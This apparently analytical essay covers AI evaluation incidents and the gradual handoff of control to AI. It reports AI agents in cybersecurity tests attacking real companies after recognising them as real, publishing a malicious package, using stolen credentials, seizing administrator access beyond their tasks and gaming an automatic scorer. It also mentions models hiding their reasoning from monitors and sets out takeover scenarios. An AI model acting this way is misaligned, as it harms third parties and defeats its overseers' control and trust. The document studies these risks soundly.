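OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July, halted its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and by the next day had found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a fourth break-in, from January, in transcripts that its search had missed.

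| Developer | When the break-ins happened | When the developer found out | How they became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, then OpenAI its part |
| Anthropic | January, and from April | 24 July and August | Anthropic disclosed them |
| Google | May | By July | The *Wall Street Journal* asked in September |
| Meta | No date given | No date given | Meta confirmed it on 5 August |

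In all four of Anthropic's cases, the instructions to its model, Claude, described the testing environment as a simulation without internet access. The environment actually had a live connection that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, the security firm Irregular, knew about, so the agents did not have to break out of anything to get online. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

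The models differed in how they responded to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four of its runs it recognised that the company was real, and carried on. It reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems ran it in the hour or so before the repository removed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
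- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

The last case resembles OpenAI's, where agents given impossible tasks caused most of the damage. The agents in both cases had no good way to give up.

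In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and was encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own. By September, it judged instead that the models had been misaligned because they had acted recklessly and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run with clearer signs that the internet was real, it usually continued attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model's good behaviour may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment and no coordination between agents. It has given METR broader terms than OpenAI did, including access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permission for staff to share confidential information.

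Meta's case was similar to the earlier ones. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error, and a Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much like those in the earlier incidents. Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, 2026).

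Irregular was also running the test in which Google's Gemini models got into three companies' systems in May. Gemini reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Willison notes that Google had known since July but said nothing until the *Wall Street Journal* contacted it. Google justified its silence by saying that the model had done no harm and had ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real. This is a poor reason, because Opus 4.7 kept going after it identified its target as real. Other developers needed to know about that risk even if Gemini had behaved well.

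One supplier built or ran the tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google, and a single kind of mistake may explain most of the cases, so there were fewer separate failures than the list of companies suggests. An error at one outside firm could therefore put the agents of three frontier developers onto the real internet. There were probably more cases than are known, since Anthropic found its own only by searching for them, and the two affected organisations it first reached had noticed nothing.

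Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further test, by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. This case falls outside the pattern because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. Whether the incident was an accident or an ill-considered choice depends on whether they had foreseen such actions and accepted the risk.

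### Does a test count as a deployment?

One objection is that none of this was deployment. The developers ran their models only to measure them, in environments built for that purpose, and a laboratory accident is different from a product release. The distinction matters in practice because if every test counted as a deployment, a rule requiring evidence before deployment would forbid the tests that produce the evidence.

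The developers intended these tests as measurements, but the tests affected companies that had never heard of them. Hugging Face had to rebuild its machines regardless of what OpenAI called the run. OpenAI's agents had been accidentally deployed by 26 May, when some agents in a separate run used other people's credentials to create material on Hugging Face.

The first note and the first internet access came during training, not testing, and OpenAI trained the main model while the message board was available. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing parts of their environment that were off limits, so the model had in effect practised for the evaluation before it began.

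The objection does expose a difficulty with the first premise. A considered decision needs evidence about what a system can do, and much of that evidence comes from running the system with tools, so no developer can have all of it before the first run. Developers can still test weaker versions first and assume that a model is dangerous until they have measured what it can do. Anthropic draws a similar lesson from its own incidents and wants testing environments to meet the same security standards as any other system its models run in.

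### Was it only cheating on a benchmark?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that we can learn much from it about humanity's future. The agents were trying to get a passing mark. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents that drew them off course. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI had also given some agents far more time to reason than its customers get. The agents gained nothing, often interfered with each other, and mostly stopped when their runs ended. Hugging Face was able to repair the damage.

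Much of this is right. The agents did nothing that would be hard to reverse, so the incident does not support the second premise, that an AI's actions over a limited time can have lasting effects. The agents probably could not have shaped humanity's future even if they had tried.

Still, while trying to pass a test, the agents collected credentials, administrator control and the help of hundreds of other agents, which would be useful for almost any goal. OpenAI found that some had stopped working on their own tasks and were gathering access for the group. One objection to the first premise is that an AI can't become powerful unless somebody deliberately gives it power. This case weakens that objection, because on 19 July the agents had control of a cluster of OpenAI's computers, although nobody had given it to them.

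OpenAI took nine days to notice the break-in, even though its agents made little effort to hide from people and worked mainly on deceiving the automatic scorer. A more ambitious AI that tried to avoid human attention would presumably be harder to catch. But this break-in happened during a hacking test, where signs of hacking look normal. The same behaviour from an agent fixing billing software would stand out more, and OpenAI already had monitors on most of its coding agents.

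Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Companies that now watch their evaluations may well get others, but the gap between these agents and more dangerous ones was small. On the day OpenAI finally noticed, agents running a different internal model had used material the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to the shared server. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity about six weeks later. Its later training differed from Astra's, so Astra might have behaved better, but this close relative was loose in OpenAI's systems before anyone there understood what the agents were doing.

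## How small permissions add up to a transfer of control

OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them, but most AI systems gain authority less noticeably, as people who find them useful let them do a little more each month.

Permissions also combine in ways that are easy to miss. An AI that can read a company's internal email but can't send anything has no way to leak it, and one that can write to customers but can't see internal email has little to leak. An AI with both permissions can send confidential messages to people outside the company. Twenty permissions make 190 pairs. Whoever approves the twentieth should consider it alongside the nineteen the AI already has, but in practice a busy manager just checks that the new request looks reasonable.

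### From useful to indispensable

Drift tends to follow a sequence. An AI proves useful, people can't check its work fast enough, they check less of it, and they gradually lose the skill to check it. By then, giving it up would be very hard. Anthropic has published enough about its own engineers to trace much of this sequence there.

Claude's record at Anthropic makes it hard to argue against giving it more work. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company added to its codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In April it made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it.

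Someone then has to review the extra code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company says human review has become a new bottleneck. If reading a colleague's changes carefully took an hour a day in 2024, it would now take a full working day. The company can slow down, hire many more reviewers, or find a way to read less of the code.

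Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed code change before it goes in. In a test on the company's past work, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot's website. People had let those bugs through, so adding the tool to human review is an improvement. Replacing human review with it is harder to justify, because a model may miss the same kinds of bugs as the model that wrote the code, and the tool would still have missed about two-thirds of the bugs in the test.

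Once people check less, it also becomes harder to tell how much checking the AI needs. Anthropic reports that its staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it less and less often. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Much of this improvement is probably real, since Claude has also improved on outside tests. But a session counts as successful if a Claude model judges that the agent clearly did the job without needing corrections, and supervisors also make fewer corrections when they stop looking closely.

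The evidence that people are losing the skill to check AI's work is weaker. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are only two remarks from a large company, and an engineer can stay good at reading code without writing it, at least for a while. Losing this skill would matter most if people later had to take the work back.

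In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic as saying that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", which means having AI build its own successors. If so, a manager who cut back Claude's role in research would be putting the company's future at risk, and few people would do that on a vague suspicion.

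### What Anthropic's figures measure

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing measurements of how far AI has taken over its research. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. That August figure was up from under 1% in February, according to 杨's *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

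The measure uses a scale based on one from Epoch AI. An AI "leads" a piece of work if it does most of the work while people give it fairly high-level instructions and supervise. In more than 90% of the work, the AI had reached at least the level below, "collaborates". It had not reached full autonomy in any of the work. Anthropic estimated these shares using ratings from its own models, so Claude was in effect helping to assess its own role.

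Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, up from an earlier figure of 80%, and engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to a stock-market filing summarised in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The rise from 80% may be partly due to a difference in what was counted. The 80% figure covered only lines that went into production code, and Anthropic's leaders were already estimating 90% or more with scripts and experimental code included.

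None of this translates directly into productivity. Anthropic itself called the earlier eightfold increase almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain. Redwood Research had argued in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers might be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog added that the share of work AI does is misleading because having AI changes which work a company takes on. For example, the 800 fixes in April raised Claude's share of the code without replacing anyone's work, because Anthropic says that kind of work wouldn't have happened otherwise.

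The figures show even less about authority. A speechwriter who writes 90% of a president's words still can't sign a law, while an agent that writes 1% of a company's code has a great deal of authority if that 1% controls who can log in to what. Measuring Claude's authority would require knowing which of its changes take effect without a person's approval, and how often reviewers reject the rest.

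Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at the company at the same time in August. To measure how well it oversees them, Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions. Its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 20,000 in all. Checking a billion decisions at ten seconds each would take about 17,000 people a month of full-time work, so people can't have looked at more than a small fraction. The blocked share is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many of the other decisions the system should have blocked.

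People still run the most important work. METR studied Anthropic from August to October. According to Globaia's summary of the results, the company progressed about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup. Most of this came from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

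### Normalisation of deviance

A long run of unchecked decisions without a disaster can reassure an organisation enough that it accepts risks it would once have refused. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the Challenger disaster. The space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. That cold morning, the rubber rings in one of the booster rockets' joints failed to seal it, and hot gas escaped.

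Vaughan traced the decision to launch Challenger back over several years. The boosters' design allowed for no damage to the rings, but engineers found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated, concluded that the ring had material to spare and a second ring behind it, and accepted the risk. When they found worse damage after later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. By 1985 gas had got past the first ring altogether, and they found technical reasons to accept that as well. The night before the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their data, and the manufacturer's managers withdrew the advice.

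Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though she had expected to find that they knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. Each decision to accept damage went through the proper procedure and became the starting point for the next. She also found that NASA's division of work hid the seriousness of the problem from people who saw only summaries.

The same thing could happen to a team that reviews an AI's work. The team reads every change at first, then lets one through unread during a busy week, and nothing breaks. Leaving small changes unread becomes normal, and the next exception is a slightly larger change. The OpenAI staff who let the agents' run continue on 27 June may have made a similar judgement.

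Vaughan's account explains how safety margins shrink better than it predicts how often this leads to disaster. She studied an organisation that had a disaster, and many others have tolerated small anomalies for decades without one. AI developers also have an advantage over NASA because they can test a model thousands of times, whereas NASA had flown only 24 shuttle missions before Challenger's last. But NASA's engineers could measure the damaged O-rings after a flight. Developers may have nothing comparable to measure when an agent behaves well with limited authority, even if it would behave badly with more.

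### Trust first, decisions later

An organisation can lose the ability to check an AI while still making all its own decisions. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) therefore separates two changes that people often treat as one. In a *trust handoff*, AIs become able to seriously harm or overpower people if they tried, so people rely on them not to try. In a *decision handoff*, AIs make the important decisions in practice, even if people formally approve them.

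Both come in small and large versions. His large examples are from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that he and several colleagues published in 2025:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Trust handoff | A programmer has Claude write most of his code, knowing it could hide security flaws that he wouldn't notice | Thousands of copies of an AI called Agent-4 work throughout a company's data centres, help run its network security, and design their own successor |
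| Decision handoff | He stops choosing how the program is organised and accepts whatever Claude suggests unless it is obviously insane | A committee formally commands an army of superintelligent AIs but approves nearly everything they propose, including a treaty they negotiated with their Chinese counterpart |

The committee in the last example still has the right to object. It used to object, but each time the AI patiently explained why the objection was wrong, the members came to agree, and raising it had only wasted time. Kokotajlo compares this to a child king who trusts his grand vizier to manage the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone predicting whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind rather than the king's.

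Trust handoff, the point at which AIs become able to take over, will usually come before they make all the important decisions. People would need extraordinarily good controls to let AIs make those decisions without being able to take over, and Kokotajlo finds that hard to imagine. It is easy to imagine the reverse, where an AI that does only technical work in a data centre might be able to seize the company's computers while people still make every strategic decision. In the version of *AI 2027* that ends in an AI takeover, trust handoff happens around September 2027. For at least several months afterwards, chief executives and politicians keep arguing and giving orders, and the AIs obey them as part of their own plan.

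A trust handoff can also go unnoticed because it depends on what an AI *could* do, which can change without anyone granting a new permission. Suppose a company lets an agent maintain its network in January and installs a more capable version in June. The January agent was not skilled enough to hide a back door, but the new one could easily hide one. The company has handed over trust through a routine update, and its staff see an agent doing the same job better, which is also what they would see if the agent were planning to betray them.

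Kokotajlo's group expects most leaders of AI programmes to trust AI too early, while the risks are still high, and to hand over decisions too late, long after human approval mostly just slows things down. Kokotajlo also discusses reasons to hand over control deliberately. If control passed to AI through drift, leaders would lose that choice, because the handoff would happen before anyone had weighed those reasons.

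### Is there a line to cross?

Kokotajlo published his essay as a rough draft, and some readers disliked its terms. One objected that they lack a clear threshold. Kokotajlo suggests that in an ideal world people might never hand over trust, because different AIs would monitor one another. But his mildest form of trust handoff is almost the same arrangement, in which AIs from different companies all monitor each other and could win only by colluding. If the same system can count as trust handoff or as an alternative to it, a person who wants to avoid trust handoff and a person who thinks it inevitable may not disagree. The reader also worried that people would defend the very weak claim that AIs running the economy could take over if they all coordinated, then switch to the much stronger claim that a reckless handoff is bound to happen.

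The objection holds for the large version of the question. Kokotajlo agreed that he would like the concepts to be easier to measure, but he didn't accept that they were unfalsifiable. A single organisation has a more manageable problem because it can ask about particular AIs and a particular harm, such as whether an agent could put a back door into the payment system without anyone finding it within a month. Security staff can test that by planting harmless back doors and seeing how many the reviewers find. The answer would still be a probability, but the organisation could set a limit and notice when an update pushed the probability past it.

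The same reader pointed out that society already depends on people who could overturn it. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and workers could take everything shareholders own if they all united. Nobody describes this as shareholders "handing off trust" to the working class, so perhaps the phrase makes an ordinary kind of dependence sound sinister.

Kokotajlo liked this analogy and said it left him dissatisfied with his own terms. It weakens the idea that depending on others is dangerous in itself. But workers are safe to depend on largely because there are millions of them, with different interests and loyalties, so a conspiracy among them would be slow and hard to hide. Copies of one AI model share weights and so tend to react alike, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests. The reader accounts for this by proposing to ask instead how much oversight there is, and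 whether power is concentrated in one AI or spread over several competing ones.

Another reader suggested adding "epistemic handoff", such as when a president makes every decision personally but bases each one on an AI's briefings. That president may be closer to the child king than the official record suggests. This is probably the easiest kind of drift to miss, because the AI can write briefings without being given any permission to act.

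### When institutions no longer need people

Workers' ability to refuse also protects them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made this the centre of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power, and even without any sudden jump in AI's abilities. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, states and cultures have, on the whole, a record of serving people fairly well.
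2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content.
3. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and what these systems produce may move away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as a product that is addictive, AIs may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
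5. The systems affect one another. A company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on changing the law, and the new law can increase its profits.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, possibly not even enough to secure their own survival.

The second premise has some historical support. Governments that get most of their revenue from oil depend less on their taxpayers, and many are undemocratic. But Norway is rich in oil and very democratic. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can outlast a government's financial need for its citizens, at least for some decades. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and staff its army, so we can't tell from Norway what happens when that need disappears too.

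Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in a reply on LessWrong that the conclusion doesn't follow. He doubted this kind of failure is plausible if developers can make each AI do what its users intend at little extra cost. People who own such AIs could ask them how to protect their own interests, and could notice when a company or government was working against those interests. Greenblatt worried more that a small group would use obedient AIs to seize power, a risk that calls for different precautions.

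Kulveit answered this sort of reply in a follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). When he warns that the economy could stop serving people, he often hears that the state will redistribute the wealth. When he asks what will keep the state serving people, he is pointed to some other institution. The protection always seems to come from whichever system is not under discussion.

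Greenblatt's reply is strong against the fourth premise, since an AI that does what its owner wants can help the owner resist a harmful incentive. It is less convincing for people who own little and whose work nobody needs, because good advice is not much use to people with nothing to bargain with. It also leaves open whether owners who follow their AIs' advice on everything are still in control or only nominally so. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues does show that aligning individual AIs might not be enough to prevent disempowerment, but it doesn't establish that disempowerment is likely. Laws and voting rights might hold for longer than they fear, and people could still decide to keep certain jobs for humans.

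### Do people set the pace?

If change is slow enough, people may notice what they are giving up and object. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than progress in AI's abilities will. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They object to two common views, that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and that today's institutions are fixed.

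Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. They want people to ask next whether trials could be faster without being less safe, and they favour reforming institutions as well as relying on them. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, gave an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. The two expected controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work, so that people would keep authority over systems that do most of the labour.

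They also doubt that AI is close to taking over AI research. In their first tests of open-ended work, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers that leading AI agents produced. They see a widening gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer and tasks where it can't. This agrees with METR's finding at Anthropic and is good evidence that AI researchers have not yet handed a large share of their decisions to AI.

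It is weaker evidence about trust handoff, because an agent doesn't need to write a good research paper to hide a flaw in a company's network. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a shared server while failing at their assigned tasks.

The limits on speed also differ between organisations. A hospital has regulators, professional bodies and lawyers who can slow a change. An AI company changing its own internal procedures faces far fewer such limits, and has strong commercial reasons to remove the rest. Anthropic suggests that finding and fixing bottlenecks "may become the most important skill for any organization". Human review is one of those bottlenecks, and also one of the main ways people keep control. Kapoor and colleagues are probably right that most of society will change more slowly than AI companies expect, but they give less reason to expect this of the companies themselves.

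Even when control shifts slowly, the extra time helps only if someone uses it to object. A hospital that hands its rota, hiring and budget to an AI over ten years has plenty of chances to do so, but whether it does depends on someone having the job of looking at all three together.

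## Choosing to put an AI in charge

People can also give an AI broad authority in a single decision, knowing that it might be dangerous. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) points out that developers might release a powerful AI themselves, or even put it in charge of a large company, whereas much early writing on AI safety assumed that they would try to confine it and that the danger lay in its escape. He gives five possible reasons: profit or competition, ethical belief, confidence that the AI is safe, desperation, and crime or terrorism. All except crime or terrorism, which are deliberate misuse, could lead well-meaning people into an ill-considered deployment.

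### Why a developer might let go

A company run by an AI could make decisions faster, take in more information and avoid office politics. This would put pressure on its competitors to give their own AIs as much freedom. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, expects startups to go first, because an established company has more to lose if the AI malfunctions. He cites Knight Capital, which lost hundreds of millions of dollars when its trading software malfunctioned, as evidence that companies will accept large risks for enough profit. But Knight's managers never knowingly accepted a loss of that size, so the case mainly shows how much money companies already entrust to software.

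AI developers provide better evidence. Fortune (2026) reports one researcher's view that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* quotes a similar prediction from Anthropic that, without global coordination, companies and governments will face hard safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure.

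A developer who believes that confining an AI is cruel might free it. Sotala imagines a designer who comes to see the AI as something like a child. The belief that AI will end up ruling no matter what anyone does seems more common in 2026. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticises this view in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told his audience that people in the industry agree on this view because they think AI rule is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

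*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who believed that a handover to AI was inevitable. He didn't prefer rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but he saw no other option once superintelligence (AI that is better than the best people at everything) existed, and he feared human extinction more. We can't tell from one employee and the impressions of insiders how widespread this belief is. It is dangerous where it exists, though, because someone who thinks a handover is bound to happen has little reason to ask whether a particular handover should go ahead.

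People may be confident that an AI is safe because they think it is too weak to do harm or because they think it shares human values. Either belief may be correct. In August 2026, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra at about the same time. These were different models, so both companies may have been right. A long report at least lets other people look for mistakes in the reasoning, which they can't do when a chief executive simply feels sure of an AI after watching it do well for a year.

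Desperation can make a reckless choice rational for the person making it. Sotala mentions someone who is dying or losing a war. Suppose a dictator expects to be overthrown and killed within a week, and thinks that releasing a dangerous AI would give him a one-in-five chance of survival. If he cares only about himself, it is rational for him to release it. In the other four cases out of five, most of the harm would fall on everyone else. A company about to go bankrupt has a milder version of the same incentive.

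### When a government decides

A government could give an AI control of its army, police, courts and tax system, whereas a company's AI would have to seize an army or persuade someone to hand one over.

Military rivalry pushes governments towards giving AIs authority because people are slow. Sotala describes the US military's aim of moving human operators from "in the loop", where they must approve each attack, to "on the loop", where they supervise and can intervene. By 2012, some missile defence systems gave their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. If an enemy stops requiring human approval for its weapons to attack, continuing to require it starts to look like a handicap. Officials also have a personal reason to defer to an AI, because they can blame it if its advice turns out badly.

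A developer's refusal does little to stop a government that wants the technology. Early in 2026, the Pentagon stopped using Claude after Anthropic sought limits on its military use. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Neither company was offering an AI to put in command, but a government that wanted one could probably find a willing supplier.

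Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. OpenAI failed to connect warnings that different teams had noticed, even though those teams were free to talk to each other. On a classified project, the engineer who knows how a model fails may not be allowed to know what the military uses it for. Some of this secrecy is justified, since publishing how a missile defence system makes decisions would help an enemy defeat it. A small committee of legislators with its own technical staff could still examine the system in private. Without something like that, most of a parliament might not know there was a decision to make.

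A president or prime minister can often act through orders and contracts without a vote. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that in June 2026, investors and executives complained that the US government was deciding ad hoc who could use frontier models before it had clear rules. A government could also use this kind of discretion to widen an AI's authority.

The person who decides to put an AI in charge might also gain from doing so. Daniel Kokotajlo, who proposed the distinction between trust handoff and decision handoff, compares AI with nuclear weapons in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). A president can't easily use a nuclear arsenal to become a dictator, because threatening to bomb one's own cities doesn't win votes, but an obedient superintelligence would be useful in domestic politics as well as in war. This is a strong reason to require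 a legislature's consent, though that consent wouldn't guarantee careful thought. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers, less than seven weeks after the attacks of September 2001.

### The case for handing over on purpose

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny make the best case for deliberately handing control to AIs. They argue that refusing to rely on AIs will become less and less competitive, and that people won't be able to control sufficiently capable AIs anyway. If developers are going to depend on AIs sooner or later, they would do better to choose which AI to rely on and when than to become dependent without deciding to.

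The proposed handover is very broad. AIs would do nearly all the work of building better-aligned successors, manage outside dangers such as a reckless rival, and make the strategic decisions. People would still decide long-run questions, such as how to govern the Earth, and a group of people or a human institution could still correct the AIs.

Such an AI would have to meet demanding conditions:

- It is not *scheming*, which means pretending to be aligned while pursuing aims of its own.
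- It accepts correction from the people it answers to and does not try to gain power over them.
- It works carefully even when nobody can check the result, as in much conceptual research on alignment.
- Its judgement about safety research and strategy is about as good as that of the best human experts.
- It stays this way through the equivalent of decades of work, during which it keeps learning and its copies influence one another.

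Even if it were imperfect at the start, a good enough AI would use its position to make its successors wiser and better aligned, and they would do the same for theirs. Greenblatt and Stastny call this range of starting points the "Basin of Good Deference". They are fairly confident that something like it exists but don't know how hard it is to reach. With a good start, they tentatively put the AIs' chance of managing the risks above 90%, even with a lead of only about a month over the dangers outside.

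That estimate leaves out much of the problem, because the essay mostly assumes that someone has already dealt with scheming and other faults that would make tests misleading. Developers could then test the AI's behaviour on hard tasks and improve it until it did well. But a scheming AI would also do well on those tests, so the results mean little unless the assumption holds.

Greenblatt and Stastny recommend handing over to an AI only slightly more capable than the minimum the job requires. A weaker AI is probably less likely to scheme and easier to oversee during training. It would also be fast enough, since an AI as capable as a top human expert might work more than 30 times as fast. They worry that companies will instead postpone the handoff and keep building stronger AIs, because handing over sounds more frightening than making a more powerful model.

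### Three months to do a century's work

A worked example explains why anyone would consider this. Suppose a careful company is three months ahead of a reckless rival. To deal with the rival it needs a much more powerful AI, and making that AI safe would take human researchers between 25 and 125 years. The work has to go faster by a factor of

25 ÷ 0.25 = 100 to 125 ÷ 0.25 = 500.

AIs might do research much faster than people. Suppose they think 50 times as fast. Replacing 1,000 human researchers with 100,000 AIs might add another factor of 10, rather than 100, because extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Working around the clock might add a factor of 3. Together, these factors would make the AIs 1,500 times as fast.

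Human checking would use up nearly all of that advantage. One per cent of 25 years is three months, so if people had to do even a hundredth of the work themselves, it would take the company's whole lead. In the 125-year case, they could do only a five-hundredth. Waiting for a more capable AI would also leave less time for the work. If the company uses two of its three months to train one, the required speed rises to between 300 and 1,500 times the human rate, so on these numbers the company must hand over soon or miss the deadline.

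Every number here is a guess, and the conclusion is sensitive to several of them.

A company can't know exactly how far ahead it is or how reckless its rival will be. The deadline may also move, since a government could restrain the rival or the rival's project could fail. If an AI seizes power in the first month, these events can no longer save the company, so it should treat an early catastrophe as worse than a late one.

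Nobody has measured how long it would take to make a much more powerful AI safe. If it would take people five years, AIs would need to work only 20 times as fast to finish in three months, and people could do a twentieth of the work themselves in that time. If it would take people a thousand years, even AIs working 1,500 times as fast would miss the three-month deadline, because they would complete only 375 years' worth of work. The argument for a complete handoff therefore applies only when the amount of work falls between these extremes. As a partial answer for the harder cases, Greenblatt and Stastny suggest that the AIs could gain more time as they worked, for example by helping to negotiate with rivals.

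An AI that thinks faster still has to wait for its experiments to finish. If a hundredth of the work is waiting for training runs, that waiting takes up the three months, just as human checking would. Greenblatt and Stastny expect this kind of safety work to depend more on thought, and less on computing power, than work on making AIs more capable. That would help, but they don't claim that experiments become unnecessary. It's also possible that 100,000 copies of one model would all overlook the same mistake.

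**The AI's judgement.** The best human experts disagree strongly about how to handle powerful AI, so an AI that only matches their judgement may not be good enough. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that it would be, because experiments could settle many disagreements and there would be enough AIs to pursue several strategies at once. Public models don't seem to have reached the experts' level, judging by their poor results on open-ended research.

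**The AI's honesty.** Handing control to an AI early is safer only if weaker AIs are less likely to scheme. That seems plausible, but a more capable model might need fewer training tasks, so its developers could design each one more carefully. Reports about today's models are also discouraging. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites insiders who say that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors.

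The example also assumes that the company handing control to an AI is the responsible one. Its rival could run the same calculation and conclude that it is the responsible one. A chief executive who wanted power could use the calculation as an excuse.

An early handoff could therefore be the least bad choice for a company that had no better options and had very good evidence that its AI wasn't scheming. No developer has publicly shown that it is in that position. Greenblatt and Stastny themselves say that a rushed handoff carries huge risks and that more time would be much better.

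### Plan A: ten more years

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026 by Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, proposes a way to get that time. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen. Plan D, the default, is to race ahead without slowing down for safety.

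Kokotajlo explains Plan A's four principles in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox. Governments would prevent AI research from running out of control at AI speed, make AI companies publish how they train their models, and spread the technology widely so that no small group controls it. They would also keep the progress reversible, because computing power would keep growing during the delay, perhaps by a factor of 10 or 100, and the race would restart much faster than before if the deal collapsed. The two countries would therefore agree to destroy the data centres built since the deal.

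Each country would regulate its own companies and check on the other's. About 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect, and a secret project using smuggled chips would fall behind. That protection would weaken if someone discovered how to train a superintelligence with far fewer chips. In the mid-2030s, the countries would pause development at AI that outperforms top experts, and the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment.

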